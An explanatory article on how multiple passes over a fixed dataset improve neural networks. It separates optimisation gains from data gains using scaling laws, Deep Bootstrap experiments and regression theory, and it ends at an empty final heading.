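# How optimisation on a fixed dataset changes neural network capability

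## What does it mean to train a network on a fixed dataset?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the function's outputs more closely fit a collection of examples, the dataset. The dataset is fixed if nothing from outside is added to it during training. A network can keep improving on a fixed dataset because one pass through the examples rarely extracts all the useful information in them. As developers run short of good text, it matters more how far this improvement can go and when only new examples will help. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe computing power for training as growing faster than the supply of high-quality data.

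### Steps, batches and epochs

A minimal example is a model with one parameter, w, that predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by w. Suppose w starts at 1 and the first example is a 2-kilometre journey that cost 6 euros. The model predicts 2 euros. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. With squared error, a common choice, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, here 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because the gradient is negative, increasing w would lower the loss. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.60 euros and the loss falls to 5.76.

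A second step on the same journey still improves the fit, moving w to 2.28 and reducing the loss to about 2.07. A learning rate of 0.125 would have moved w to the exact answer, 3, in one step. But other journeys have different prices per kilometre, and a model that changes to fit each one exactly in turn fits none of the others. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, warns that too large a learning rate makes the average loss increase.

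Large networks work the same way, with billions of parameters and a slope for each. They also average the slope over a batch of examples before each step. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, ε for the learning rate and m for the number of examples z in the batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L(z_i,\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

An epoch, or pass, is one complete run through the dataset. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, one epoch takes 20 steps for a dataset of 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50. Four epochs take 80 steps and use the same 1,000 examples each time.

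For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14% (e to the power −2).

### Held-out loss, overfitting and capability

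A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since a big enough network can memorise the examples it was trained on. Researchers therefore keep some examples from the same source out of training and measure the loss on those. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens of web text for this purpose in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the loss on the held-out examples rises while the training loss keeps falling, the network is overfitting, which means it is learning patterns that occur only by chance in its training sample.

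Repeating examples opens a gap between the loss on the training set and the error on new examples. Bengio shows that if every example comes fresh from the source and is never reused, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the error on new examples. Each step therefore works directly on that error, on average. This no longer holds on a second pass, because the parameters already depend on the examples. The steps then follow the slope of the loss on one finite sample, which may or may not be a good guide to other text.

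Regularisation is any measure that limits overfitting. Early stopping ends training once the held-out loss starts to rise. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero. Lovelace and colleagues trained language models with a standard weight decay and with one ten times stronger. The stronger setting reduced overfitting on repeated text, but it gave a worse loss at every compute budget when the models went through the text only once.

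Loss also differs from capability, which is what a model can do on tasks. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or problems. Loss averages over every token, most of them routine, while a benchmark may count only whether the final answer is right. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend.

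That sounds fatal for anyone who wants to use loss as a yardstick, but the trouble is smaller when the data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved states of models during training. Models that had trained on the same corpus and reached a similar loss also performed about equally well on test tasks, and this was true across model sizes, optimiser settings and even quite different architectures. A change of corpus shifted the relation substantially. (Their measure on the tasks was the loss on the correct answer, which moves more smoothly than the share of questions answered correctly. One model followed the expected curve on a science test without ever beating chance.)

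*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) checks more directly whether held-out loss is a good guide to capability. It trained models on 200 million tokens of text, chose the best training recipes by held-out loss alone, and ran three benchmarks only at the end. With regularisation, accuracy improved smoothly with model size, much as the loss had. This is limited evidence, because the models were small and the benchmarks were fairly easy. Still, held-out loss looks like a reasonable guide when the dataset is fixed, and a much poorer one for comparing models that learned from different data.

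### Four meanings of "more training"

People use the phrase "more training" for at least four different changes:

- more gradient steps on the same examples, which means more epochs;
- fresh examples, which the network has not met before;
- a larger model, which makes every step costlier but adds no examples;
- a better method, such as a better optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), a better learning rate or better regularisation, with the examples and the model size left alone.

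Well-known comparisons often change several of these together. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared a new model, Chinchilla, with an older one, Gopher, that had used the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, where Gopher had scored 60.0%. There is good evidence for the usual conclusion that Gopher was too big for its data. But Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser, which lowers the loss on its own according to the team's tests, and it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training.

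Method is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer picks before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Researchers running a small experiment can therefore easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for that of a shortage of data.

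Even adding steps is less simple than letting the machine run on. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run, on a schedule fixed in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly hurts the result. A reading taken a quarter of the way through a long run therefore overstates the loss that a properly planned short run would reach, and a comparison based on such readings flatters long training. (Hoffmann's team blames this effect in part for the earlier conclusion of Kaplan and colleagues that extra computation should go mostly into bigger models.)

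Some improvements in method do not involve training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent progress to techniques that let a system use more computing power for intermediate steps before it answers.

Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining starts from random parameters and teaches the network to predict a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions politely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

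### The Chinchilla law

For pretraining there is a simple formula that connects loss to model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 training runs, and it now goes by the name of their model:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited number of training tokens.

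Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly with the original paper's constants. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had worsened the fit. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With this β, doubling the tokens reduces the last term by about 22%, and halving that term takes nearly seven times as many tokens.

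A second formula gives the cost. Kaplan and colleagues count roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction for one token, and about twice as many again to work out the gradient. That makes six, so the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where D is the number of tokens that the network processes. A token costs the same on its fourth appearance as on its first.

Together the two formulas determine the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens, since doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can process. With the corrected constants, the optimum is around 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run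 after training. Researchers call such models "overtrained", which doesn't mean overfitted, since the extra tokens can all be new to the model.

The law assumes that training goes through each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues state that all the runs in their analysis covered less than one epoch, and they leave repeated passes to future work. Under that condition, D measures both how many examples the network has had and how much training it has had, because every new token adds to both. The team explains the last term, B/D^β, by noting that training takes a finite number of steps and uses only a sample of the possible text. Their theoretical argument for the term's shape is based on how quickly gradient methods converge as they take more steps. Single-pass runs can't show that B/D^β reflects only a shortage of data, because the amount of data and the amount of training always increase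 together in those runs.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 100 million parameters on a corpus of 1 billion tokens, in batches of 500,000 tokens. The losses below use the corrected constants.

| Run | Unique tokens | Tokens processed | Gradient steps | Operations | Loss from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the corpus | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.68 |
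| Four passes over the corpus | 1 billion | 4 billion | 8,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | not covered |
| One pass over 4 billion fresh tokens | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.25 |

(The original runs used at least 5 billion tokens, and the uncertainty on B is more than half its value, so the losses are only illustrative.)

The four-pass run and the run on 4 billion fresh tokens take the same number of steps and use the same compute, four times that of a single pass over the corpus. They differ only in whether the last 3 billion tokens are new. The drop in loss from 3.68 to 3.25 therefore combines an optimisation gain, from taking 8,000 steps instead of 2,000, with a data gain, from using new text for the extra steps. Separating the two gains requires the loss of the four-pass run, which the law doesn't give. Setting D to 4 billion would treat the repeated tokens as fresh and give 3.25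 again. When Lovelace and colleagues did this for their own runs on repeated data, the predicted losses were too low, and the error grew with the number of passes.

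## How can gains from optimisation be told apart from gains from data?

A researcher can separate the effect of extra steps on loss from the effect of extra examples only with runs in which one grows without the other. In single-pass training, the two always grow together. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) shows that a model with N parameters trained with compute C processes C/(6N) tokens. This number is at least the dataset size D, and equals D only when training makes a single pass.

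### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains the same model four times, using the same batch size and a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of each run. The losses below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Unique tokens available | Tokens processed | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.60 |
| 4 billion | 1 billion | 3.60 |
| 1 billion | 4 billion (four passes) | 3.32 |
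| 4 billion | 4 billion (one pass) | 3.30 |

Training for one pass over 4 billion tokens instead of one pass over 1 billion lowers the loss by 0.30, from 3.60 to 3.30. Four passes over the original 1 billion tokens lower it by 0.28, to 3.32. This 0.28 is the optimisation gain, the improvement from more or better training steps on a fixed set of unique examples. Replacing the repeated tokens with fresh ones, at the same number of steps, lowers the loss by another 0.02, which is the data gain.

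Extra data helps only when training would otherwise repeat text. A developer who owns 4 billion tokens but trains on only 1 billion gains nothing from the other 3 billion. The credit given to data and to optimisation therefore depends on which is added first. If the developer adds the text first and then the computing power for more training steps, the text gets no credit and the computing power gets 0.30. In the reverse order, the computing power gets 0.28 and the text gets 0.02. Both splits are valid, and the definitions above choose between them by convention, counting the steps first.

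The split also changes with the length of training. If the invented example is extended to 40 billion processed tokens, 40 passes over the small corpus might end at 3.35, after some overfitting, while 40 billion fresh tokens might give 3.05. Relative to the first run, the optimisation gain is then 0.25 and the data gain 0.30. Optimisation therefore accounts for 93% of the improvement at 4 billion tokens but only about 45% at 40 billion, so anyone reporting such a percentage should also give the length of the run.

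### Three sources of error

Learning theory has a standard way to describe what is going on here. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from four predictors. The best possible one is f*. The best one that the chosen family of models can express is f_F. The member of that family with the lowest loss on the n training examples is f_n, and f̃_n is the one that training actually delivers, usually after stopping short of the minimum. Writing R for the average error on new examples, the excess over the best possible predictor is

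$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The error can be split into three terms, each averaged over the random choice of training examples. Approximation error comes from a family of models that is too limited, such as networks that are too small. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, because the model that fits the sample best is not the one that best fits the distribution it was drawn from. Optimisation error comes from failing to find the best fit to the sample.

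Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the number of examples is the binding limit, and large-scale if computing time is. The labels depend on the developer's resources, so even a trillion tokens make a small-scale problem for a developer with more computing power than it can usefully apply to them. In a small-scale problem, the developer can keep training until the optimisation error is negligible, and only the other two errors remain. In a large-scale problem, it is better to optimise roughly and use the time to process more examples.

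Their analysis of the large-scale case covers only convex problems (those whose loss has a single valley) and models that are linear in their parameters. They compare four gradient methods in this setting. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example for each step, is poor at reaching the exact minimum of the training loss, but it has among the best guarantees for error on new examples in a given training time, because the computation per step does not grow with the dataset. A method can therefore be worse at minimising training loss and still produce a better predictor.

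Fresh examples mainly reduce estimation error and extra steps mainly reduce optimisation error, but data gain and optimisation gain are not identical to these error terms. Optimisation error can be negative. If f_n has memorised chance features of the sample, a run that stops early may do better than f_n on new examples, and further steps then raise the held-out loss while the fit to the training set keeps improving. Nobody knows f_n for a large network, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that single-pass training never reaches it. Data gain and optimisation gain can be measured in practice, because each is a difference between runs that a laboratory can carry out.

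The shift in balance during training is easiest to understand in a model simple enough to solve. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies a linear model that learns a long list of features, from strong to weak. The k-th feature takes a time proportional to k^b to learn, where b describes how quickly the features weaken, so after time t the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) features. A dataset of P examples contains enough information to learn a number of features proportional to P, and a model with N parameters has room for a number proportional to N. The lowest of these three counts determines the loss.

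Early in training the lowest count is the one set by time, so more steps help and more data would not. Later the model reaches the limit set by P, and from then on only new examples help. In simulations by Bordelon and colleagues, b is 1.25, which implies that doubling the dataset lengthens the useful training time by a factor of about 2.4. If every example is fresh, the data limit disappears and only time and model size constrain the model, though a finite batch still adds some noise. The theory leaves out how real networks change their features as they learn. When they trained networks that did so on images, the loss followed substantially different power laws, so the order in which the limits take effect is probably more trustworthy than the exponents.

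### Two laws for language models

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues measured the effects of data and of steps separately, in two sets of fits. One law gives the loss for a model of size N on a dataset of D tokens, where training continues until the held-out loss stops falling:

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The other gives the loss after S steps when data is effectively unlimited:

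$$L(N,S)=(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}+(S_c/S)^{\alpha_S}$$

Here S is the number of steps taken with very large batches, and the remaining letters are fitted constants, with slightly different values in the two laws. For a model with 100 million parameters, the law in data gives a loss of 2.96 with 1 billion tokens and 2.82 with 4 billion, a drop of about 0.13. The law in steps gives a loss of 3.84 after 2,000 steps and 3.16 after 8,000, a drop of 0.68.

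The figure of 0.13 for data applies only if the developer takes as many steps as are useful, and the figure of 0.68 for steps applies only if text never runs out, so the two can't be read as separate gains from data and optimisation. Separating those gains requires the loss after 8,000 steps on 1 billion tokens. Neither law gives that loss, and calculating it would take a law in N, D and S together.

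Kaplan and colleagues do offer a partial bridge. They argue that the learning curve on a limited dataset should stay close to the curve on unlimited data until overfitting sets in, and they derive a lower bound for the step at which training should stop:

$$S_{\text{stop}}\gtrsim S_c\,\Delta^{-1/\alpha_S}$$

Here Δ is the loss that the shortage of text adds, compared with training the same model to convergence on unlimited data. With their constants, the bound for the same 100-million-parameter model is about 18,000 steps on 1 billion tokens and about 84,000 on 4 billion. Four times the data therefore allows nearly five times as many useful steps, which resembles the pattern in the solvable model. They also trained 300-million-parameter models on subsets of different sizes. The held-out loss typically followed that of the run with unrestricted data, then diverged from it. The gap between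 training loss and held-out loss greatly overstated the harm from limited data, so it is a bad measure of the gain from data.

The data was not literally unlimited, though. The standard run lasted 250,000 steps with about 524,000 tokens in each batch, or 131 billion tokens. The training set held about 22 billion, so a full run went through it nearly six times. The team treated the data as infinite because all but the largest models showed no sign of overfitting. That is reasonable for fitting a curve, but the resulting law for fresh data already reflects some repetition.

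### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

A more direct approach is to train the same network on repeated data and on fresh data, and compare the results. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) did this for image classifiers. In its "Real World", a network trains for t steps on a fixed set of images, reusing them as needed. In its "Ideal World", the same network trains for t steps with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, but every batch contains new images. The name comes from the bootstrap in statistics, which draws repeatedly from one sample instead of collecting new ones.

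Their starting point is a complaint about the usual way of dividing up test error (error on held-out examples):

$$\text{Test}(f_t)=\text{Train}(f_t)+\left[\text{Test}(f_t)-\text{Train}(f_t)\right]$$

Modern networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. The training error is then zero, and the equation reduces to the statement that test error equals test error. They propose another split, in which f_t is the Real World network and f_t^iid the Ideal World one:

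$$\text{Test}(f_t)=\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{iid}})+\left[\text{Test}(f_t)-\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{iid}})\right]$$

The first term on the right depends only on how fast the network learns from fresh examples. The bracketed term, which the paper calls the bootstrap error, is the extra error that comes from reusing old examples. It is the data gain, measured in error instead of loss.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, has 50,000 training images, so matching 100 passes over them in the Ideal World would take 5 million fresh images. To get enough, the researchers used a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 to produce 6 million similar pictures, then labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. Real World networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures for 100 epochs, while Ideal World networks trained on 5 million, using each once.

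The Real World and Ideal World results ended close together for fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) and a vision transformer. The team also drew 500 convolutional designs at random, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and found that the two results were often within 3% of each other. At an equal number of training steps, a hundred times as many unique images made little difference. Results were similar on a second task, telling hunting dogs from birds in real photographs, where the Real World networks trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs. The Ideal World was only approximate in this task because the team had 155,000 photographs and had to reuse them, going through the set up to eight times with random crops and flips.

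Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters to a fully connected network with 1.17 billion, which could represent every function the smaller one could. Both fitted 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also improved much faster in the Ideal World, where there is no fixed sample to fit. The usual explanation for its better generalisation, that gradient descent happens to prefer good solutions among the many that fit the sample, does not cover this faster learning. How quickly a design learned from unlimited data largely predicted how well it generalised from limited data. The paper rightly puts "because" in quotation marks when it connects the two, since it is still unexplained why convolutional networks learn quickly from images.

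The number of images still matters. Both runs stop when the Real World network misclassifies fewer than 1% of its training images, or when the planned epochs run out. With a larger training set, the network takes longer to reach that error rate, and the extra useful training steps account for most of the benefit. A larger set also narrows the gap between the two worlds, but this effect is smaller.

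The stopping rule also limits the claim. After the 1% point, the Real World network barely changes while the Ideal World network keeps improving, so the data gain must grow. The experiments therefore give no evidence that repeated data helps as much as fresh data beyond that point. Even before it, the gap is not always small. It was larger with small samples and without random crops and flips, and very large in a toy linear regression with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions.

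Carrying this over to language models would also be a mistake because the result depends on the choice of measure. The 3% figure refers to "soft-error", which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. On the ordinary logarithmic loss, which language-model researchers mostly use, the two worlds diverged drastically even for images. Long training on repeated images makes a network put nearly all its probability on one answer, and the loss is very large when that answer is wrong. A language model would also have to memorise its corpus almost word for word before its training error fell to 1%.

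Some separate evidence on text comes from *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), which compared single-pass and multi-pass training for two image networks and for GPT-2-small, a small language model, on a large collection of web text. In all three cases, the multi-pass runs at first matched the single-pass runs step for step, then fell behind by an amount that depended on the batch size. With repeated data, smaller and therefore noisier batches eventually reached a lower loss than large ones, whereas with fresh data, large batches were better at every step count. The size of the gain from data therefore depends partly on an optimisation setting.

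### What each experimental design can identify

These studies and others like them use three basic designs.

| Design | Stays the same | Changes | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Model, number of steps | Unique examples | Data gain at that training length | How much the steps contributed |
| Equal examples | Model, unique examples | Number of steps | Optimisation gain, and when extra passes stop helping | Whether fresh examples would have done better |
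| Matched loss | Model, final loss | Unique examples and passes | Effective data | The size of either gain in loss |

The Deep Bootstrap experiments use the equal-steps design, and *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning by using fewer examples for more epochs while keeping the number of updates constant. The main difficulty is that the design requires fresh data from the same source. If the extra text is better or worse than the original, the comparison measures quality as well as quantity. Lovelace and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by fitting the Chinchilla law to their single-pass runs, predicting the loss a repeated run would have reached with fresh tokens, and subtracting that prediction from the observed loss. The difference estimates the data gain, though its accuracy depends on that of the fitted law. The estimated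 gain grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

Small gains also disappear easily in noise. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between otherwise identical runs with different random starting points at roughly 0.02, the same size as the invented data gain at 4 billion tokens. One pair of runs could not establish a gain that small. (Nakkiran and colleagues report medians over ten trials for their main comparisons.)

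The equal-examples design needs no new data, and it addresses the question that a developer with a fixed corpus has. But each number of epochs needs a separate run so that the learning-rate schedule can finish. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trains every configuration through its own complete schedule. It still found that the best number of epochs on a 100-million-token corpus changed with model size, so an optimisation gain measured on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

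A run's loss can be converted into effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in a single pass. In the invented example, one pass over fresh text gives a loss of 3.60 at 1 billion tokens and 3.30 at 4 billion. If each doubling lowers the loss by the same amount, a single pass would reach 3.32, the loss of the four-pass run, at about 3.6 billion tokens. Repeating the original billion tokens three times therefore lowered the loss as much as about 2.6 billion new tokens would have. (Learning theorists call the ratio of effective to unique data, here 3.6, the effective reuse rate.) The 40-pass run, whose loss is 3.35, has only about 3.2 billion tokens of effective data, despite using ten times the computation.

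The same method works with compute as the unit. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) repeated documents that made up a tenth of the training tokens and varied how often each one appeared. At the largest scale, a run without repetition would need about two-thirds of the compute to match the loss of the most harmful setting. Such figures are easier to grasp than hundredths of a unit of loss, but they depend on a reference curve for fresh data. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss causes a large error in the estimated number of tokens.

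In all three designs, the result can depend on whether the runs share the same training settings or each use the settings that suit them best. Nakkiran and colleagues ran exactly the same code in both worlds, which isolates the effect of fresh images under one recipe. A developer short of text would adapt the recipe to repetition. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay at ten times the standard strength cut their fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70%. Where overfitting is the main problem, a comparison under the standard setting therefore overstates the benefit of fresh data, because better regularisation would have avoided some of the loss from repetition. Under the definitions used here, that part of the improvement belongs to optimisation, because it needs no new examples. Tuning the repeated run and the fresh run separately gives the most informative comparison, but it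 also takes the most compute.

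## Why does seeing the same examples again still help?

A linear regression model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can use algebra to find its best learning rate for training on repeated examples and for training on fresh ones, so comparing the two fairly takes very little work. The model is far simpler than a language model, but it shows the main reason why one pass over the data leaves useful information unlearned.

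### Common and rare features

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares from two inputs, the distance and whether the journey started at the airport. Airport journeys cost 5 euros extra, and all fares vary randomly by about 2 euros. Ten of the 1,000 journeys in the dataset started at the airport. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is low, so each airport journey closes 1% of the gap between the model's surcharge and the surcharge in that fare.

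Every journey carries information about the price of distance, so the model learns the distance weight well in one pass. The surcharge weight gets only ten updates in that pass. Each update closes 1% of the remaining gap, so about 90% of the gap is left after the first pass, when the model's surcharge is about 48 cents. Later passes continue to close the gap from there.

| Training | Updates to the surcharge weight | Error from unfinished learning (euros) | Typical error from random variation (euros) |
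|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 1,000 journeys | 10 | 4.52 | 0.06 |
| Ten passes over 1,000 journeys | 100 | 1.83 | 0.40 |
| 50 passes over 1,000 journeys | 500 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| One pass over 50,000 fresh journeys | 500 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

(The figures ignore interactions between the two weights.)

After 50 passes, the weight has almost reached the average surcharge in the ten airport journeys. That average is typically 63 cents away from the true surcharge, and more passes cannot correct it. The extra steps cut the error from about 4.50 euros to about 63 cents, which is the optimisation gain. Fresh journeys would have cut the error to about 14 cents, so the data gain is roughly another 50 cents.

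Repetition lets the model finish learning the surcharge at a low learning rate. At 30 times the rate, the ten airport journeys would close about 97% of the gap in a single pass, but every random deviation in a fare would also move the weights 30 times as far, and the weight on distance would never settle.

Theorists describe this in terms of directions, which are combinations of inputs. A direction's strength, its eigenvalue λ, is the average squared size of the inputs along it. The airport input is 1 for one journey in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so its λ is 0.01. After t steps with learning rate η, a fraction of about e^(−ηλt) of what there is to learn along a direction remains unlearned. Weak directions therefore take more steps to learn, as in the solvable model of Bordelon and colleagues.

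### The effective reuse rate

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, worked this out for K passes over N examples with d directions, using one example per step and a constant learning rate. When K is large, the excess loss (the loss beyond what random variation makes unavoidable) is approximately

$$\frac{c\,\lambda_d}{2}\,e^{-2\lambda_d\eta KN}+\frac{\sigma^2\,\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2 d}{2N}$$

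Here λ_d is the strength of the weakest direction, tr(H) is the sum of the strengths, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and c is the initial squared error in the weakest direction. The first term is the error that remains because learning is unfinished. The second is the error that arises because, with a constant learning rate, each noisy example keeps moving the weights. The third is the error from having a finite sample, like the 63 cents above.

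More passes allow a lower learning rate without increasing the first term, and the lower rate shrinks the second. The best rate is roughly log(KN)/(2λ_d KN), so it is almost inversely proportional to the number of steps. The third term depends only on the number of unique examples, so repetition stops helping once that term dominates.

Yan and colleagues measure the benefit by the effective reuse rate, the ratio of effective to unique data, which they write as E(K,N). Each run uses the constant learning rate that suits it best. In symbols, with R* for the lowest excess loss that any such rate gives,

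$$E(K,N)=\frac{1}{N}\min\{N' : R^*(1,N')\le R^*(K,N)\}$$

Their theorem covers the two extremes:

$$E(K,N)\approx\begin{cases}K & \text{if } K \text{ is far below } \log N\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{4\lambda_d d}\,\log N & \text{if } K \text{ is far above } \log N\end{cases}$$

At first, then, each extra pass is worth nearly as much as a pass over new data, but E later levels off. A single pass over N′ examples reaches an excess loss of about σ² tr(H) log N′/(8λ_d N′), while many passes over N examples reach σ²d/(2N). Setting the two losses equal and solving for N′/N gives the ceiling on E, and the noise σ² cancels out.

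Since tr(H)/d is the average strength of the directions, the ceiling depends on the ratio of this average to the smallest strength. If the average is ten times the smallest, the ceiling is 2.5 log N, or about 35 for a million examples and 52 for a billion. If all directions were equally strong, the ceiling would be about 3.5 for a million examples.

These numbers illustrate the large-N limit and are not predictions for real datasets. Including one term that vanishes only for enormous N raises the 35 to about 44. The proof also requires K to grow no faster than N^0.1 and, ignoring constants, N^0.1 exceeds log N only beyond 10¹⁵ examples.

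The growth with log N is also less significant than the title of the work suggests, because it comes from a weakness of the single-pass method used for comparison. Many passes bring the excess loss down to a multiple of 1/N, but a single pass at a constant learning rate only reaches a multiple of (log N)/N. Lowering the learning rate during training removes the extra factor. Yan and colleagues show that with a suitable decay, the limit on how much repetition can help no longer grows with the dataset, and is of the order of the ratio between the strongest and the weakest direction. That ratio can be very large, so repetition may still help a great deal.

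### Long tails and hard problems

Language has a long tail of rare words and facts, so a fixed list of directions with a definite weakest one models it poorly. Yan and colleagues therefore also solve a case with noiseless labels in which each example contains a single feature. The i-th feature occurs with probability proportional to i^(−f), following Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies. The average squared size of its input is i^(−g), so rarer features also move their weights less each time they appear.

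Even without noise, repetition eventually stops helping, because a model can't learn a feature that never occurs in its data. A dataset of N examples contains roughly the N^(1/f) most common features, and training for KN steps is enough to learn about (KN)^(1/(f+g)) features. Extra passes therefore help until the model has learned the features in the dataset, which happens at about K = N^(g/f). The ceiling on E also grows as N^(g/f). In simulations with f = 3.5 and g = 1, the fitted exponent was 0.279, compared with the predicted 2/7 (about 0.286). At that rate, a dataset a thousand times larger raises the ceiling about sevenfold, compared with a factor of 1.5 in the example above.

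With noisy labels, the number of useful passes also depends on what the model has to learn. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) describes a problem by two exponents. The strength of the i-th direction falls as i^(−a), and its contribution to the correct answer falls as i^(−b). After L steps on N examples, the model has learned about the first L^(1/a) directions. The remaining directions add an error of about L^((1−b)/a). Each learned direction adds noise of about 1/N, for a total of about L^(1/a)/N. More steps reduce the error from unlearned directions but increase the noise, and the two balance at L = N^(a/b).

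If a is larger than b, this point comes after more than one pass. Up to about

$$N^{a/b-1}$$

passes, reused examples count as fresh, in the sense that the loss falls at the same rate as it would with new data. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, that is N^(1/3) passes, or ten for a thousand examples and a hundred for a million, leaving out constants and logarithms. In simulations with these exponents, the excess loss fell with dataset size at close to the predicted rates, N^(−0.25) for a single pass and N^(−0.33) for repeated ones.

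Repeated training can use less data without using more computation. Suppose a developer has a compute budget of 10¹², counted as steps times parameters. With the same exponents, the best split is about 100 million steps on a model with 10,000 parameters. Single-pass training needs 100 million examples, while repeated training gets the same rate of improvement from a million examples used a hundred times each.

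The analysis uses a learning rate that falls during training. This matters for the earlier objection because it means that larger datasets can be repeated more times even when the single-pass method is good, provided that the data has a long tail and the answer depends on that tail. If b lies between a and a + 1, however, one pass already matches the best rate.

For many years, theory held that a single pass over the data was statistically optimal, while practitioners made several because the results were better. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018) reconciled the two in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*. They proved that one pass is optimal only for "easy" problems, and that for a class of "hard" ones several passes reach the best possible rate where a single pass does not. A problem is hard when the answer relies heavily on directions that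 are weak in the data. In their example, a model has to build a step function out of smooth waves. The sharp edge requires many high-frequency waves, which are the weakest features.

In the notation above, a hard problem has b smaller than a. With a = 3 and b = 2, a single pass reduces the error in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes eight times the data. Repeated passes reach n^(−1/2), for which four times the data is enough. They need about √n passes to do so. (Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues warn that the proof gives only a bound on the best number of passes, but their simulations on synthetic data followed the formula.)

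### A test on language models

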